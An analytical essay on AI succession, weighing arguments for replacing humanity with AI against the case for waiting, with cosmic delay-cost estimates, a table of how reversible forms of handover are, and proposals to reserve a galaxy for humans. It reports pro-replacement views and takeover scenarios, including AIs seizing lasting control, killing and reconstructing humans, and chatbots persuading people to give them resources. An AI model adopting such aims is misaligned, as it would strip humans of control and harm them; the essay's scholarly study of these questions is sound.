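# Irreversibility, option value and the small cost of delaying an AI succession

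## The case for waiting before an AI succession

An AI succession is the passing of control over the future from humans to AI systems. Humans may survive a succession, but one that leaves no humans is a replacement. Most people who write about the risks of advanced AI treat a replacement as a catastrophe to prevent, but a smaller group of researchers, founders and philosophers thinks that AI civilizations could be better than ours and that, if so, humanity should let them take over.

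One reply to this group is that humanity should wait, whether or not they are right about the value of AI civilizations. Waiting here means not carrying out a succession now while keeping the ability to do so later. Nobody can reverse the replacement of humanity, and the universe is so large and will last so long that a delay of some decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the value it could hold.

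### Who favours a succession, and who merely expects one

The idea of an AI succession is several decades old. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The prospect did not much alarm him, because he thought of the machines as humanity's children. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* opens with this passage from the book.

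The most active promoter of AI succession today is probably Daniel Faggella, who runs the market-research firm Emerj and organises symposia on what he calls a "worthy successor". He defines this as a mind so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide "the future path of life itself", according to WIRED's 2025 report on one of these events, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella wants such a successor, but he also expects humanity to be displaced. On a podcast quoted in Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he predicted that once artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches humans across cognitive work) exists, humanity will "fade out" before long, without much control over how, though perhaps with "a nice way of bowing out". The case for waiting is a response to people who want succession.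 It doesn't answer those who think succession will happen whatever anyone decides, unless waiting is first shown to be possible.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), combines the two claims more explicitly. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel he argued for inevitability in four steps:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
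- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton thinks it follows that succession to AI or to augmented humans is coming, and he encourages people to think positively about it. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he likewise says people should meet the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". When a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to the Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. But he also told Patel that he wanted change to be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. It's not obvious how these two remarks fit together.

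It is hard to tell how many people in AI agree with them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Faggella held in New York in September 2025, attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived, because the AIs had been trained on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. The article also names Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Verdon wrote that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

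Vox calls the view highly influential. Its article establishes that people inside leading laboratories hold it, but attending the event is weak evidence of agreement. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool, and some guests were transhumanists, who want to enhance humanity and keep some version of it going.

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Shiller, makes the most careful argument for replacement. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, and that leaving out human vices will be comparatively easy. He adds the principle that we should greatly improve future generations' well-being where we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if our choice changes who comes to exist. He argues that nearly everyone accepts a similar principle,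 that we should not enrich ourselves when doing so harms future people far more than it benefits us, and that it's hard to find a good reason to accept one and reject the other. Because land, energy and materials are finite, and artificial creatures could turn them into better lives than humans can, he concludes that humanity should engineer its own extinction. He describes this as the "good and decent" thing to do, without calling it an obligation.

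Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, also want AI successors, but as a fallback. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that their extinction would be a loss. If climate change or an incurable virus were about to make humans extinct anyway, artificial heirs could preserve some of that value. This position is compatible with waiting, as long as preparing the fallback doesn't itself cause the succession.

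### Violence, dying out and handing over

Shiller has in mind a replacement in which one generation raises artificial children instead of biological ones, or a "gradual petering out" in which each human generation is much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. A replacement could also be violent, with AI systems or people using them killing everyone, but Shiller rules out that kind, along with any deliberate suicide and forcing the change on people who don't want it.

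He also says that nobody should be barred from having natural children. If people keep that freedom, humanity can die out voluntarily only if every remaining community chooses to stop having children. Kulveit argues more bluntly in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why such ideologies spread, that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main routes to replacement in practice are force and trickery.

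In the remaining case, humans survive the transfer of control. They might live comfortably for a very long time while AI systems make the decisions that shape the future. The transfer could be deliberate, or it could happen piecemeal without anyone choosing it, as in the last of Sutton's four steps. Shiller allows that a token number of humans might remain in small communities for the sake of diversity, and that version of his proposal would be a succession but not a replacement.

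Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a commentary on Lavazza and Vilaça, calls an extinction "benign" if the species disappears while its members live on in posthuman form, and "malignant" if the members are gone too. Merging with machines could involve both. A biologist at Faggella's symposium was enthusiastic about merging with AI and added that only a select group would make it through, so the same event could be benign for that group and malignant for everybody else.

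### Three moral views

How good or bad an AI succession would be depends on one's moral theory. On the consequentialist view, an act is right if it leads to the most value overall, whoever enjoys it. This view favours a succession if AI civilizations would hold much more value than human ones. Violence counts against a succession only because of the suffering and loss it causes, which a large enough gain could outweigh.

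On the rights-based view, people have claims that nobody may override merely to produce more value, such as the claim not to be killed. Violently replacing humanity would therefore be wrong, however good the successors were. If humanity died out because everyone freely chose not to have children, that may violate nobody's claims. A transfer of control that leaves everyone alive, but that most people never agreed to, is harder to judge.

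On the person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway. The happiness of trillions of AIs that would otherwise never exist is no reason to create them, so on this view Shiller's argument fails because its principle about future generations is false. A succession could still be good if it cured the diseases of people now alive, or terrible if it killed them.

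### The argument for waiting, set out in premises

The argument can be stated as follows.

1. Waiting leaves a succession available later.
2. Nobody can undo a replacement.
3. We are unsure whether a succession would be good, or permissible.
4. We can learn more about this before deciding.
5. Each year of delay costs only a tiny fraction of the value that the future could hold.
6. So we should wait.

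For a succession to remain available, humanity has to get through the waiting period with its civilization and technical knowledge intact. That depends on the hazard, the yearly probability that a catastrophe destroys the future while we wait. The option could also be lost without a catastrophe, for instance if a government made a ban on succession permanent and then became impossible to remove. Humanity also has to be able to wait collectively. Sutton's opening step, that nothing gives humanity a unified point of view, directly challenges this, because if any one of several developers can start a succession, the others don't preserve much by holding off.

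A succession is most clearly irreversible when AI systems replace humans, since no humans would be left to change their minds. Strictly, the premise also requires that the successors could not or would not bring humans back, and that reviving humanity would not count as undoing the loss. If humans survive a transfer of control, it is irreversible only if the AI systems would be unwilling to return control or humans would be unable to take it back. The premise as written covers only replacement, so anyone using the argument against every kind of succession needs to add a premise about transfers of control.

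The uncertainty is partly about facts. Shiller assumes that we can build conscious minds and says that he cannot properly defend this in his paper. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* raises the possibility that consciousness accompanies only a tiny subset of useful information processing, in which case successors could outcompete us without experiencing anything. Erler doubts that such a world would hold much value and asks how many of us would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, even if we gained encyclopaedic knowledge. Other doubts are moral, such as who would be entitled to make the decision. The premise requires real doubt in both directions. Someone who is certain that replacement is wrong should conclude "never" rather than "not yet", and someone who is certain that it would be good needs no further evidence.

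The case for waiting assumes that people can learn something before the decision that could change it. Kulveit thinks that humans are far from the limits of how wise they could become, individually and even more so collectively, and that a handover chosen by a mature humanity after reflection would be very different from one brought about by competitive pressure. He also warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. Some chatbot personas already persuade people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. If opinion about succession shifts over the coming decades, manipulation may cause part of the shift, and the assumption holds only to the extent that people can tell manipulation from learning.

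The delay cost, d, is the fraction of attainable cosmic value lost for each year of waiting. The premise that d is tiny holds only if most of that value lies far away or far in the future, where a later start makes little difference. Treating a tiny d as a small loss also assumes that losses should be measured as a share of the total. A consequentialist may well accept this. But on the person-affecting view, if someone dies during the delay whom an earlier succession would have saved, that is a large loss, whatever share of cosmic value one lifetime represents.

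These premises support waiting only if the expected gain from a later, better choice exceeds the loss from delay and the hazard combined. The conclusion also has no time limit. If all five premises are true this year, they may well be true next year and in a century, and the argument would then support waiting forever. Its defenders need to explain when further learning stops being worth the delay.

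### Delaying a succession and delaying AI

This argument is distinct in principle from the case for slowing down AI development, though people often confuse the two. A society could postpone succession indefinitely without postponing AI, by building more and more capable AI for medicine or engineering while keeping humans in charge. Carson had this in mind when he told the symposium that AI could be "just a tool for us". A society could also halt AI research for decades and learn nothing in that time about whether a succession would be wise. A general delay holds back whatever AI would do for people now alive, which a delay of succession alone need not do.

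How far delaying a succession requires delaying AI development depends on whether humans can control systems smarter than they are. If Sutton is right that the most intelligent things end up with the power, building superintelligence in effect commits us to a succession, perhaps a few years later, and the only way to wait is to hold back that kind of AI. Someone who thinks control is feasible can consistently favour fast development and a late succession.

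An online exchange with Matthew Barnett shows the argument in use, and also how easily the two delays merge. Barnett is a co-author of an essay which, as Kulveit quotes it, presents the only real choice as hastening the technological revolution or waiting for others to start it. A commenter replied to him that the changes AI brings are very likely to be irreversible, that we are still learning about AI, and that more time to plan before training the most powerful systems makes it less likely that we get stuck with a poor outcome. In the commenter's view, a 2 percent better chance of "utopia" over "mediocrity" matters far more than getting to utopia ten years sooner. (Barnett objected that the same reasoning would have counselled delaying the industrial revolution.)

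If the 2 percent means two percentage points, and utopia has a value of 1 and mediocrity a value of m, the better odds are worth 0.02 × (1 − m). A ten-year delay loses at most 10d, where d is the share of utopia's value lost per year. If mediocrity is half as good as utopia, waiting is better whenever d is below 0.1 percent a year, and Nick Bostrom's estimates of "astronomical waste" imply a far lower figure. But the two-point improvement is an illustration, not a measurement, and the calculation leaves out the risk of catastrophe during the delay. If the future were otherwise close to certain to be a utopia, an extra 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe in each year of waiting would cancel the whole gain.

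The commenter was writing about when to train the most powerful AI systems. The reply becomes an argument about succession only if we also assume that training those systems would give them control, or that the ten years would be spent deciding whether to give it to them.

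## What a delay costs on a cosmic scale

The best-known estimates of the loss from delay come from work on settling space, not on AI succession. They measure how much value humanity forgoes by reaching other stars and galaxies later than it could have. They apply to succession if only AI systems would settle space, because delaying succession would then delay settlement. If humans could start settling space themselves, with AI as a tool, the loss from delaying succession would be smaller than these estimates. It would consist only of whatever AI civilizations would have achieved beyond what human ones did in the meantime.

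### From astronomical waste to safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. Bostrom borrows an estimate that a civilization with very advanced technology could use the energy of one star to perform 10⁴² operations per second, and he puts the human brain at about 10¹⁷ operations per second. One star could therefore run 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a simulated life lasts a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

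Simulated minds matter in this way only if they are conscious, so Bostrom repeats the calculation for biological people. He assumes that 10¹⁰ of them could live around an average star, slightly more than the Earth's present population. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would mean over 10¹³ fewer lives, which is still more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

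The supercluster is only a small part of what a civilization could settle. Bostrom considers only the supercluster because the larger the region, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have settled it first. In another passage, quoted in *How big is the cosmic endowment*, he assumes no such competitors and estimates at least 10⁵⁸ human lives for the whole future.

Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically influence lasts for years or decades. A delay therefore loses a small fraction of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe (extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential) loses all of it. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

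This exchange rate implies an upper limit on d. One percentage point of risk is worth 0.01 of the attainable total. If a delay of 10 million years loses no more than that, each year loses at most 0.01 / 10,000,000 = 10⁻⁹, or one part in a billion. This is a limit rather than an estimate because Bostrom writes "over" 10 million years. The lifespan of galaxies suggests a similar figure. If a region can support a steady level of value for T years, starting a year late loses 1/T of it, and T is in the billions.

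Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the rule that people have drawn from Bostrom's argument, that we should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. It argues that many other ways of improving the long-term future are about as valuable in expectation. This doesn't change d, but it means that waiting could help in more ways. If the future is nearly certain to go ahead in some form, making it 1 percent better justifies as much delay as raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. Most people who are unsure about a succession are asking how good the resulting civilization would be, so improving the future is probably more relevant to them than making survival more likely.

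### Galaxies slipping out of reach

Bostrom estimates the number of potential lives lost while nearby stars go unused. Delay also reduces the number of galaxies we could ever reach, because the accelerating expansion of space is steadily carrying distant ones beyond the range of anything sent from Earth.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how fast the affectable universe shrinks. This is the region that something leaving Earth now could ever reach at up to the speed of light. He measures it in comoving distance, which factors out the expansion of space so that galaxies keep roughly fixed positions. Measured this way, light leaving Earth today gets slower and slower and never travels farther than 16.5 billion light years. A sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies. Light that leaves a year later has a year less to travel, so the radius shrinks by about one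 light year per year.

The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius. When the radius r shrinks by a small amount Δr, the volume therefore shrinks by a fraction of about 3 × Δr / r. Here that gives

d ≈ 3 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

At this rate it takes about 55 million years to lose 1 percent. Ord gives the same result in rounder numbers, writing that the affectable universe loses "about one part in 5 billion" of its volume each year and 1 percent in 50 million years. His galaxy count also agrees. He estimates that about three galaxies a year become unreachable, and three out of 17.5 billion (his estimate before rounding) is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

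The share of reachable matter lost to a year's delay is almost the same however fast the spacecraft are. A ship that maintains a tenth of the speed of light can reach a sphere with a tenth of the radius reachable at light speed, and that radius shrinks a tenth as fast. The slower civilization can therefore reach only a thousandth of the matter, but it loses the same share of it each year. Ord finds that this holds down to about 2 percent of light speed. Below about 0.2 percent, ships may not be able to leave the Milky Way at all, in which case cosmic expansion doesn't reduce what they can reach.

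Multiplying d by the length of the delay gives an accurate estimate of the loss for any wait that people might seriously consider, but not for much longer ones. Ord puts the loss at about 20 percent after a billion years and 80 percent after 10 billion, while multiplication would give an impossible 180 percent for the 10-billion-year delay. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group remain within reach.

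### Stars burning their fuel

While humanity waits, stars keep radiating energy that nobody uses. How much this matters depends on whether a future civilization could get energy from matter in general or only from starlight. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star like the Sun radiates only about 0.07 percent of its mass over its lifetime. Spread over ten billion years, that is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its mass a year, less than one two-thousandth of the loss from expansion. If a civilization could convert even a modest share of mass into energy, it could ignore the lost starlight. Ord reaches the same conclusion and suggests black holes as a possible method, since matter turns 5.7 percent of its mass into light as it falls into one.

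Suppose instead that starlight is all anyone can ever use. A Sun-like star gives off about one ten-billionth of its lifetime output each year. Adding that to the loss from expansion raises d from about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is the same order of magnitude. Even at light speed, it takes 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within range, so for most galaxies a later start adds little to the starlight lost before anyone arrives.

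*Astronomical waste*, on the EA Forum, reaches a similar number using a shortcut it credits to the researcher Paul Christiano. The cosmos is roughly 10 billion years old, so we shouldn't expect cosmic processes to destroy much more than one part in 10 billion of its potential each year, and astronomical observations seem to fit this. I would treat this as a sanity check rather than a separate estimate, since it starts from a prior guess.

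Sandberg and colleagues argue that some waiting could even increase the total computation a civilization can do, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore gather its resources early and leave them unused for over a trillion years, after which each unit of energy could support up to 10³⁰ times as much computation. If so, the lives that Bostrom counts as lost to delay would mostly be postponed rather than lost, though a late start would still put some galaxies out of reach. Ord treats 10³⁰ as an upper bound, because hardware may not work at such low temperatures, and notes that other researchers have questioned the whole approach.

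The table applies both values of d to four lengths of delay. The last column uses Bostrom's lower, biological estimate for the Virgo Supercluster alone.

| Delay | Share lost at 10⁻⁹ a year (Bostrom's ceiling) | Share lost at 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year (Ord's geometry) | Galaxies put out of reach | Biological lives forgone in the supercluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0000001% | 0.000000018% | 3 | 10²¹ |
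| 100 years | 0.00001% | 0.0000018% | 300 | 10²³ |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% | 0.00018% | 30,000 | 10²⁵ |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | 0.018% | 3 million | 10²⁷ |

### Discounting the future

All of this gives a life in a billion years the same weight as a life today. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the result is completely different. Pushing the whole stream of value back by one year divides it by 1.03, a loss of 2.9 percent, which is about 160 million times Ord's figure. A decade of waiting would lose 26 percent and a century 95 percent. One percentage point of existential risk would be worth a delay of about four months instead of 10 million years. (This assumes that practically all the value begins with the succession. If human civilization produces value during the wait, the loss is smaller.)

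However, someone who discounts at 3 percent has almost no reason to care about distant galaxies. At that rate, value that arrives in a million years shrinks by a factor of about 10¹²⁸³⁷. The resources within a civilization's reach can't grow fast enough to compensate, because a civilization that spreads no faster than light can reach a volume that grows at most with the cube of time. Nearly all the discounted value would lie in the next few centuries and close to Earth. A person with this discount rate could still favour a quick succession, but would have to defend it by its benefits over that period, not by the 10⁵⁸ lives.

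In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord explains why most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting. Economists have good reasons to discount money, because people can invest it and later recipients will probably be richer and so benefit less from each dollar. Neither reason applies to well-being itself. People may also be impatient for their own rewards, but experiments suggest they are roughly indifferent to when others receive benefits. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually refuse to discount moral goods, but may have to compromise if our actions could affect infinitely many people.

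Risk is another reason to discount later benefits, since humanity may not be around to enjoy them. Ord accepts this but accounts for it in the probabilities of different outcomes. In the argument for waiting, this risk belongs in the hazard h, and including it in d as well would count it twice.

### A short future, or one whose end can move

A delay also loses a much larger share of the future's value if the future is short. If a civilization produces the same value every year until a fixed end date T years from now, each year of delay loses 1/T of the total. If T is a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species, waiting a century loses 0.01 percent. If T is 1,000 years, waiting just a decade loses 1 percent, and is worthwhile only if it brings a substantial improvement.

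Uncertainty about T alone matters much less. Suppose the future is equally likely to last 1,000 years or a billion. A year's delay loses one year of value either way, and the expected total is about 500 million years of value, so d is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. That is only double what it would be if the billion-year future were certain. Long futures dominate this average because they contain nearly all the value. A consequentialist who maximises expected value should accept that, but people who distrust arguments from small chances of vast payoffs may not.

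Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows that the value lost by delaying progress depends on whether the delay also postpones the end of civilization. If civilization ends because of an outside event, such as an asteroid impact or the death of the sun, a later start leaves less time. But if it ends through something it does to itself, such as inventing a weapon that destroys it soon afterwards, delaying progress also delays the end. A one-year delay then preserves all the later good years and adds one more at the present quality of life, so on that model the delay is a net benefit. Forethought takes no position on which kind of end is more likely.

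Growth complicates the case of a fixed end date. A year's delay then removes the final year and adds one more year at today's level, so the loss is the difference between the two:

d ≈ (value of the final year − value of a year now) / total value.

If yearly value eventually levels off, the top of this fraction stays the same however long the future is, while the bottom keeps growing. This is why, in Ord's summary of *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the value of bringing progress forward doesn't scale with the length of the future. He allows one exception, where value grows exponentially until the end. With growth of 2 percent a year, the final year always holds about 2 percent of the total, so d would be about 2 percent even in a future of a billion years. Ord thinks such growth is unlikely over the very long run. Because reachable volume grows only with the cube of time, it would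 require getting ever more value out of each unit of matter.

### Resources, dark energy and rivals

The estimate from Ord's geometry assumes that value is lost in proportion to the galaxies lost. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, d only halves, and if it grows with their square, d only doubles. If value depends on different parts of a civilization staying in contact, as Sandberg and colleagues suggest it might, galaxies outside our own gravitationally bound group add little, and the loss from expansion almost disappears. Strongly diminishing returns complicate the cosmic argument, though, because they make the whole future worth less compared with what happens on Earth this century, so costs to people now alive weigh more heavily.

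Ord's geometry also depends on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy keeps a constant density and makes the expansion accelerate. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. In the standard model w is −1, and measurements available to Ord in 2021 put it within about 10 percent of that value. For values between −1 and −1/3, his results stay roughly the same. Above −1/3, there would be no limit to how many galaxies a civilization could reach, and a delay would put none permanently out of reach. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. If that end lay 10 billion years away, it would add only about 10⁻¹⁰ to d.

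Rival civilizations are a more serious complication, because a late starter can lose territory to them. S. Jay Olson's *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) models a young civilization that sees another beginning to spread and immediately starts its own expansion. The faster both can travel, the larger the share of its potential volume the younger one loses. If travel is slow enough, the two never meet and the younger one loses nothing.

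For a rough estimate of how this changes d, suppose there are rivals in every direction at a distance of D light years, all expanding at light speed and starting when we would have started, and ignore the expansion of space. The frontier lies halfway, at D/2. Each year we delay moves it half a light year towards us, so we lose 3 × 0.5 / (D/2) = 3/D of our volume. With rivals a billion light years away, d is 3 × 10⁻⁹, about sixteen times Ord's figure, and waiting a century still loses less than one part in a million. The loss would be large only if a rival were close enough to arrive during the wait. Even then, a consequentialist should count the territory as lost only to the extent that the rivals would make worse use of it, since who enjoys the value doesn't matter on that view.

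### A tiny share of an enormous total

If the future could hold 10⁵⁸ lives, a year's delay at Ord's rate loses about 2 × 10⁴⁸ of them. That loss is enormous in absolute terms, but the gains from waiting are shares of the same total. Let V be the value of the whole future, d the share of it lost per year of delay, and g the share by which waiting t years would improve it in expectation. Waiting gains g × V and loses d × t × V, so it is worthwhile when g is greater than d × t, whatever the size of V. For a century, g has to exceed about two parts in 100 million. An improvement of one part in a million would be worth 10⁵² lives, over fifty times as many as the century of delay would lose.

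Here g is net of any catastrophe risk that the wait adds, and that risk could easily be a larger loss than the delay itself. In a comparison on the EA Forum, a decade's delay loses about a billionth of the attainable value, while a 0.1 percent chance of existential catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth.

V doesn't cancel out when we weigh the lives of people alive today against the cosmic total. If a consequentialist simply adds up lives, even Bostrom's biological estimate implies that one second of delay outweighs the death of everyone on Earth.

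## Which kinds of succession can be undone

The argument for waiting overstates how reversible waiting is, and may overstate how irreversible a replacement is. Waiting loses some galaxies and some lives for good, and could itself become permanent. A replacement might be partly reversible, because AI systems with good enough records could make new humans, though whether that would undo the loss depends on what was lost.

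### People, species, culture and control

A replacement would end the human species and human control over the future. Unless humans died out naturally, it would also end the lives of particular people. It might end human culture and values too. A later civilization could restore some of these more easily than others.

The loss of the species is probably the easiest to undo, because the species exists as long as enough humans do, whoever they are. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay, argues that AIs will most likely keep humans alive but leave them very little of the universe. In the comments, its author suggests that a superintelligence wanting to use fewer resources could let humanity die and restart it when convenient from genetic data and Internet archives, with AIs pretending to be humans in the first, fake society. The author adds that this "kills the presently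 living humans, but preserves the future of humanity".

DNA can't bring back anyone who died. A person grown from a dead woman's genome would be her much younger identical twin, with none of her memories. A later civilization could imitate her using archives of what she wrote or recorded, but to have any chance of restoring her, it would need a record of her brain. In *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter to AIs, Alexey Turchin (2021) asks any AI that must kill humanity to do so "in a reversible way", by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them.

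It's unclear whether the reconstructed person would be the one who died. One commenter on the forum essay, discussing cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), saw no reason to care about a copy with similar memories, comparing it to a twin brother who had split off late. Another participant thought a superintelligence could infer a mind from the positions of the atoms in a frozen brain. Mass killing followed by reconstruction might amount to a long interruption if the second view is right and the AIs preserve every brain intact, but if the first is right, the reconstructed people would be strangers with the memories of the dead. The copy would sincerely report having survived either way, so no experiment can settle the question, and it seems reasonable to treat the deaths as irreversible.

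Culture falls somewhere in between. Archives hold books and music, but not the skills and customs that nobody wrote down. An AI researcher told Vox that the human spirit would live on in systems trained on human text. That would be influence, roughly like the influence of Roman literature after Rome fell. Values raise a further difficulty, because somebody has to want the restoration. AIs could have a complete record of human life and no interest in using it. Culture and values could also disappear while humans survive, if AIs gradually shaped what people cared about.

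Control would be hard to win back. The forum essay points out that AIs no more intelligent than the best humans would still think faster, copy themselves easily, and combine what many copies had learned. It also suggests that competent AIs could stop their values from drifting, even in distant descendants. The essay presents this as reassuring, because a slight concern for human welfare would then last indefinitely. But a refusal to share power would also last, creating a lock-in, a state of the world that those living in it can no longer change.

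### Where reversal leaves human hands

Forms of succession lie on a scale, from a limited trial to extinction.

| Form of succession | Who could reverse it | What reversal would not bring back |
|---|---|---|
| Trial delegation: AIs run one function for a fixed term | Humans, by not renewing the term | Very little |
| Broad delegation: AIs run most institutions, but humans keep the skills and equipment to do without them | Humans, at a rising cost | Opportunities lost through the AIs' decisions |
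| Dependence: humans have a legal right to revoke the AIs' authority, but could not feed or defend themselves without them | Humans, only if the AIs cooperate | Those opportunities, and skills that people have lost |
| Completed transfer: AIs hold all the power and humans survive | AIs | Resources that the AIs have used up |
| Extinction with good records | AIs, by making new humans | The people who died |
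| Extinction without records | Nobody | People, species and most of human culture |

People lose the ability to reverse a succession somewhere between delegating broadly to AI and depending on it. That could happen long before extinction, and before anyone announces a handover. A parliament might keep the authority to dismiss its AI administrators for decades after it could no longer survive doing so. To find out whether they can still reverse a succession, people would have to take functions back from time to time and see whether they could still perform them. This is easy enough for one hospital or tax office, but very expensive for a whole economy.

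The forum essay describes one way this could happen. Companies keep building smarter AIs and society keeps handing over control, until some factions of AIs have enough influence to impose a lasting halt on developing more capable systems. Many people would welcome the halt, but the AIs would have chosen it, and according to the essay, they would probably have the advantage if humans tried to resist.

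The case for waiting can therefore use the premise that humans cannot reliably undo any succession once they need the AIs' consent to do so. This premise also covers transfers of control. It makes trial delegation compatible with waiting, as long as people really could end the trial.

### Keeping a galaxy, or a star

Coexistence is an alternative to both replacing humanity and waiting. AIs would settle nearly all of the universe, and humans would keep a small part. Bostrom proposed a version of this in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). Bostrom imagines an AI that does whatever is morally right, and supposes that the right thing is to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert everything it can reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to generate pleasure.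 Simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to generate pleasure, so we would probably all die.

Bostrom would rather set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies to produce pleasure, which he calls a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)". Setting the Milky Way aside would be wrong in his scenario, so he concedes that someone who prefers this doesn't put acting permissibly above everything else.

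Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, generalize this into a proposal to preserve Earth and some region around it for existing life, and to optimize the rest of the accessible cosmos for some conception of moral value. They note that Moravec had already suggested in *Robot* (1998) that superior beings pursue their goals away from Earth and leave it to ordinary humans. They consider the case for such a division strong but not definitive, and they leave open where the boundary should lie and what to optimize for.

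The cost of a reserve is easy to estimate. Let r be the share of resources that humans keep, and let q be the value humans create per unit of resources, compared with 1 for AIs. Then

gain from replacement over coexistence = r × (1 − q), as a share of the attainable total.

The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so reserving an average one gives r = 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The forum essay uses a count of about 4 billion reachable galaxies, which gives r = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even if human lives contributed nothing (q = 0), replacement would improve on coexistence by one part in 20 billion, or one part in 4 billion using the essay's count. The gain would be far smaller if humans kept only the Sun. Baum and Owe cite an estimate of 10¹¹ to 10¹² stars in the Milky Way. If other galaxies are similar, the Sun is one of at least 2 × 10²¹ stars, and r is at most 5 × 10⁻²².

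At Ord's rate of loss from cosmic expansion, giving up one galaxy out of 20 billion is equivalent to a delay of about 100 days, and giving up the Sun to one of about a ten-thousandth of a second. So anyone who accepts that a decade's delay is negligible on a cosmic scale should think the same of reserving the Milky Way, which would lose about a thirty-sixth as much.

These figures count only the reserved matter, but a reserve could also slow the AIs down. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, so the first star AIs would want is the one humans would most want to keep. Suppose the AIs could send out a few small ships but had to build everything else at Proxima Centauri, 4.25 light years away. Travelling at a tenth of light speed, they would start about 42 years late and lose roughly 8 × 10⁻⁹ of the total, which is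 much more than the Sun's own share but less than one part in 100 million.

Closing the whole Milky Way to AI industry would lose far more. The Large Magellanic Cloud, one of the nearest other galaxies, is about 160,000 light years away. Even if the AIs travelled there at light speed, starting their expansion from there would lose about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the total, over half a million times as much as the reserved galaxy contains. To keep the loss small, a reserve would therefore have to let the AIs launch their expansion from inside it. Under that more permissive arrangement, Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It estimates the loss at probably well under a billionth of long-run resources.

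### A small share can still be a great many lives

Häggström objects to measuring the loss as a share of the universe. A reserve changes nothing in the other galaxies, so he considers them irrelevant to whether it is right. Within the Milky Way, the choice might be between 10²⁴ thriving beings and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Choosing the smaller number would then be far more immoral, he argues, than anything ever done on Earth. Excusing that choice by pointing to the rest of the universe may be as misguided as excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve, but denies that it is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

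I think he's right about a strict consequentialist who is certain AIs would make better use of the galaxy. Even a small loss matters to such a person, and here it is something like 10⁴⁵ lives. The argument for waiting avoids this problem because the gains from waiting are shares of the same total. Coexistence needs a similar gain to make up for its loss.

Baum and Owe argue that people may fight over whether to build beings that would replace them, possibly in a war that destroys civilization, and that a guaranteed home for humanity could be a compromise that most sides accept. If reserving one galaxy in 20 billion lowers the chance of such a war by more than one in 20 billion, the expected gain exceeds the loss. They also see the reserve as a hedge, since some value would remain on Earth if the AIs filled everything else with something worthless. For a consequentialist, that value would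 be tiny on a cosmic scale. The hedge would be worth far more if the surviving humans could reclaim the rest of the universe, but that is doubtful if AIs already control it.

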